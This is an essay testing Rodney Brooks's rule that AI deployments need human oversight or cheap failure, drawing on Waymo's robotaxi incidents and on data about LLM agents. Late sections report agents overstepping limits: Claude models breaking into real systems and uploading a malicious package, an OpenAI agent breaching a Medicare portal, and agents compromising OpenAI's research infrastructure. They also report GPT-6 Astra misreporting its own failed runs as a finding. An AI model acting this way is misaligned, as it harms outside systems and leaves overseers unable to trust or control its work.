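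The last reply is weaker than it looks. A business that provides 400,000 paid rides a week is a success by most standards, even if it still loses money. Slower roads reduce the damage from a crash, but a car at 25 miles an hour can still kill a pedestrian. A helper who gives advice in advance is in the loop for that decision, but not for the emergency braking if something then goes wrong.

Brooks is right about finishing trips. A car that can't work out how to pass a truck can stop safely, but its passenger still needs to finish the trip, and the service depends on people to get stuck cars moving again. A single stuck car also does little harm, so this part of the job meets both of Brooks's conditions, a human in the loop and failure with minor consequences.

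Remote help works only if the car knows when to ask for it, a helper answers in time, and the answer is right. Waymo has had trouble with each of these.

### A blackout with too few helpers

On 20 December 2025 a power cut spread across San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The company wrote, in an explanation Brooks quoted, that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

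An average like the 4% limit doesn't capture this risk, because an outage makes many cars request help at once. Suppose 500 cars request help in the same minute and each answer takes 20 seconds. Seventy helpers would need more than two minutes to clear the queue, while other cars kept arriving at junctions with no working traffic lights.

The failure supports Brooks's view that the service depended on people. It also shows that stopped cars do little harm only when there are few of them. Hundreds can block fire engines. Brooks asked what would happen in an earthquake, which might also cut the phone network that the helpers and repair crews need.

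Waymo responded by removing some of the human checks. It told the cars when there was a power cut so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks objected that the company was solving a staffing problem by removing a safety feature. Whether he is right depends on how often the checks had corrected a mistake, which Waymo has not published. If they rarely did, they were delaying the cars without making them much safer.

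### A school bus and a wrong answer

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign out, because children may be crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo illegally passed such a bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Markey's office cited the finding as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

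The doubt is reasonable. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But when it asks a person what it is looking at, it does so because its own evidence is unclear, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

This helper was fully in the loop, since their answer changed what the car did, but the answer made things worse. Markey's office suggested that a slow connection or ignorance of US road rules might have been the cause. It had no evidence for either, although about half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence.

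The software has made the same kind of mistake on its own. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early. Waymo updated the software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the agency began examining in November 2026 whether the update had failed, because most of the violations came after it. A helper who made fewer such mistakes than the software would still be worth having, but nobody outside Waymo can compare the two error rates.

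### Closed freeway lanes

In May 2026 Waymos drove into freeway construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software and, according to NHTSA, gave remote staff more ability to help once a car had entered a zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

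The problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In the last three, cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident that week, a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

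California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and cited the workers inside the construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet, and by the end of November its only remedy was to keep them off freeways. None of the incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury.

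Remote assistance is least useful against this kind of error. Nothing prompts a car to request help with a construction zone it fails to recognize, and staff who wait for requests won't notice the mistake. The extra help that Waymo added in June could begin only after the car was among the workers. Continuous monitoring might catch the mistake sooner, but it would need far more staff, who would find it hard to stay alert.

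The ban is good evidence for the advice about boxing in that Brooks added in 2024. Waymo's safety record comes from ordinary streets, and it did not carry over to freeways, where construction crews and high speeds make mistakes more dangerous. The police manoeuvre is also a typical long-tail case. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on to slow the traffic. Hogan was confused on first seeing this, but guessed what the officer wanted and slowed down.

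Waymo could withdraw from freeways without losing most of its business, since it had used them in only five of its 13 operating areas. In November it also announced that one of its cars had followed a police officer's directions at a junction, lost sight of the officer and then had a collision. This problem is harder to avoid, because an officer may have to direct traffic at almost any junction in a city. Waymo had finished updating the software for it by 6 November.

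## Chatbots, coding agents and AI research

A lawyer can read a chatbot's draft before filing it, and an engineer can test a program before customers run it. A robotaxi may have to brake within a fraction of a second, so nobody can check its decision first. Systems built from LLMs should therefore fit Brooks's rule more easily than robotaxis do, provided that someone checks their output.

Brooks thinks LLMs badly need either a human in the loop or tasks where failure does little harm. In January 2026 he wrote that an LLM gives "something that sounds like an answer", because it has learned which words are likely to come next rather than facts about the world. He ran into this the first time he used ChatGPT, while adapting an old compiler to Apple's M1 chips. The chatbot told him which functions in Apple's software to call. Their names looked right, but the linker, a program that connects new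 code to existing functions, reported that they didn't exist.

He now treats coding assistants as a partial exception, writing that "real progress has been made" in a narrow but important field. He attributes this to boxing in, which means surrounding an LLM with mechanisms, not necessarily human, that limit what it can do. He predicts that companies will do this over the ten years to 2036, but says nobody has yet invented the mechanisms for most uses. In the Newsweek interview he described one possible design, in which the LLM handles the language and passes the work to other modules "that obey guardrails".

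By November 2026, Brooks was acknowledging more of AI's success. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026), he wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, the two learning methods behind current AI, were having "tremendous success after success", though he warned that they may "run out of steam".

### How often people are involved

If Brooks's rule holds for AI agents, most of their work should either involve people or do little harm when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, from customers' use of Claude in late 2025 and early 2026, and used Claude to classify each one. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

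These figures support Brooks's claim, but they are rough. The researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes identified a human where there was none, so they treat the human share as an upper bound. On the other hand, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Long coding jobs also count heavily because each one produces many calls, and software made up nearly half the sample.

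Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, but most such emails do no harm. A faulty update to a live website is easy to reverse, yet it may do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Also, 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions.

People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising more actively, or they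 may be giving it harder tasks that need more correction.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) looked at whole systems. It drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and concentrated on 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people for evaluation. Some teams deliberately met both of Brooks's conditions by releasing agents to their own staff first, where they said mistakes did less harm and oversight was easier to arrange.

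Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, let respondents skip questions, and warned against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The models in the study are more than a year old. The researchers also chose systems that had reached users, which is a bigger problem for testing Brooks's rule. If the agents that failed also stopped for a person every ten steps, human involvement doesn't explain why the others succeeded.

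More recent figures come from the AI companies themselves. Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then reviewed it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code*). In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, 2026).

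The two companies' figures can both be true, because an engineer can decide what a change should do without writing any of it. Google's figure also implies that about 12% of changes needed no steering or contribution from anyone. Whether those changes are evidence against Brooks's rule depends on how much harm they could do and whether a person reviewed them before release, and the percentage doesn't measure either.

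OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. But by mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own, so even if they did nothing but watch one agent at a time, they could watch only about a third of the work. Unlike a robotaxi's helpers, they can check the result afterwards and discard it if it's bad.

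That makes reviewing the scarce resource. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of the respondents, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. Nearly half (47%) said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. People may review that code too, but if they don't, an agent can miss the same mistakes in review that it missed when writing the code.

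### When a program checks the work

Some software checks don't rely on another model's judgement. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The original had about 535,000 lines. If the Rust version was about as long, an engineer working eight hours a day would have had to read roughly 100 lines a minute to read all of it in that time.

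Nobody reviews code carefully at that speed, so software must have done most of the detailed checking. A port suits automated checking because the old program shows what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors.

Mathematics allows a stricter check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It has 17 million lines of Lean, which would take almost a year to read at 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann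 Hypothesis* (2026).

Such cases arguably fit Brooks's rule as it stands, because the checker makes failure cheap. A bad proof or a port that fails its tests wastes some computing time, and the agent tries again, much as a Roomba bumps into a chair and turns around.

The alternative is to count automatic checking as a third remedy, alongside a human reviewer and cheap failure. Like a human reviewer, a checker raises r in the cost formula, the share of errors caught, and it does so for very little money. It doesn't reduce the harm done by errors that nobody catches. A fault in Bun that gets past the tests will crash people's programs just as badly as it would have without them.

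This interpretation fits Brooks's terms better and explains why a checker can help where mistakes are serious, as the automatic limits on trading do. If every system that catches its own errors counted as failing cheaply, "cheap failure" would become as loose a term as "person in the loop".

The Riemann proof is a poor counterexample to Brooks's rule. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), so a person directed at least part of the work. A false proof would also have wasted mathematicians' time without hurting anyone. There might have been no proof without Alpöge, though Lean would have rejected a faulty one without his help.

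Even a strict check covers only part of what can go wrong, and how much it covers depends on the work:

| Work | What a program can check | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Every step of the reasoning | Whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem |
| Port of a program | Whether the old and new versions pass the same tests | Behaviour that the tests don't cover |
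| Legal brief | Whether each cited case exists | Whether the case supports the argument |
| Research study | Whether the code runs | Whether the experiment answers the question |

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take a lot of effort. Automatic checking therefore weakens the case for human reviewers most in mathematics and software, and much less in fields where people can check an answer only by asking an expert or waiting for the consequences.

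### Invented cases, harmed users and break-ins

Lawyers have filed briefs and judges have written opinions that cite cases an LLM made up. Brooks uses these incidents to show why LLMs need restraints. Each time, a professional was supposed to check the text, so human review failed as well as the model. A program can easily prevent these errors by looking up every citation in a database of cases. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it.

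Chatbots that harm their users are a more serious problem for the rule. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

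Under Brooks's 2024 law, the user can be the person in the loop. Someone who asks for a recipe can notice that the quantities are absurd, but someone whose delusion the chatbot is reinforcing isn't a reliable check, because their judgement is impaired. If the allegations are true, some conversations have no reliable human check and can cause significant harm when the chatbot fails.

Whether that refutes the rule depends on what counts as a deployment. ChatGPT as a whole is a commercial success, and if it has also done serious harm without an effective check, it is an exception. Brooks could treat each use separately and say that ChatGPT succeeds only where mistakes do little harm. This is a sensible way to decide where to use a chatbot, but it makes the rule much harder to test, since any harmful use can be reclassified as an unsuccessful deployment. The lawsuits could also make failures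 more expensive for OpenAI by forcing it to pay for harm that has so far fallen on users.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also entered outside systems. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

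Anthropic's cases were tests, not successful deployments, so they don't contradict Brooks's rule. The company expected mistakes to do little harm because it thought the test environment was closed. The rule predicts trouble when that assumption fails and nobody is watching closely enough to step in. The incidents also support Brooks's advice about boxing in AI systems, though a company can be wrong about whether its box is closed.

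Brooks's usual explanation, that AI systems fail because they lack the general abilities to handle odd situations, fits these agents less well. They did damage because they were good at breaking into computers. A weaker model with the same accidental internet connection would probably have achieved nothing. Greater ability can therefore make errors less likely but make the remaining errors more harmful, so a more capable agent may need more supervision.

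OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff temporarily shut down a service used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Such intervention limits further damage, but it comes too late to stop the action that prompted it.

### Proofs and ordinary office work

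AI also settled other famous problems in the autumn of 2026. Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) how OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is extremely hard for many optimization problems. He reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

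Specialists had failed to solve these problems for decades. If surpassing human intelligence means solving hard mathematical problems that the best people could not, AI did so about five years after *IEEE Spectrum* ran its headline, which is soon by most standards.

The same systems do worse at an ordinary research job. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI had given six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles. Staff judged the results against the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements and that the work on every task would have needed revision or rejection.

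OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. No proof checker would have caught this, because the code ran and the error was in how GPT-6 Astra interpreted the result.

Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem when they review their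 own code.

The result is less damning than "none on any task" sounds. By October, Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do will tend to leave only those they fail. The models were also held to the standard of a specialist research group, which many intelligent people would not meet. If the two rounds were comparable, the best average rose by 17 points in about a month, although the remaining requirements may well be the hardest.

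Still, the gap between the proofs and the office work fits the distinction Brooks drew in 2017 between performance and competence. His *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* repeated in May 2025 that much of the hype about generative AI comes from people who confuse the two. We would expect a person who could prove VP ≠ VNP to notice that an experiment had failed because of its settings, but we can't assume the same of a model.

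The distinction supports the forecast only if human intelligence means everything people can do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used the narrower test of whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" passes, though it still falls well behind in important areas, and that the gaps no longer come from simple errors or made-up facts. His test leaves out physical work, where Brooks has a stronger case in predicting that robots' hands will remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036.

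Brooks's November warning that current methods may run out of steam doesn't support the forecast either. He took the phrase from the history of steam power, which by his account transformed the world repeatedly for about 200 years before other technologies solved new problems better. He also wrote that nobody knows when today's learning methods will reach that point. They could reach it long after AI has surpassed people at most intellectual work, so the comparison is a good reason to fund research on alternatives but is little evidence of how soon that will happen.
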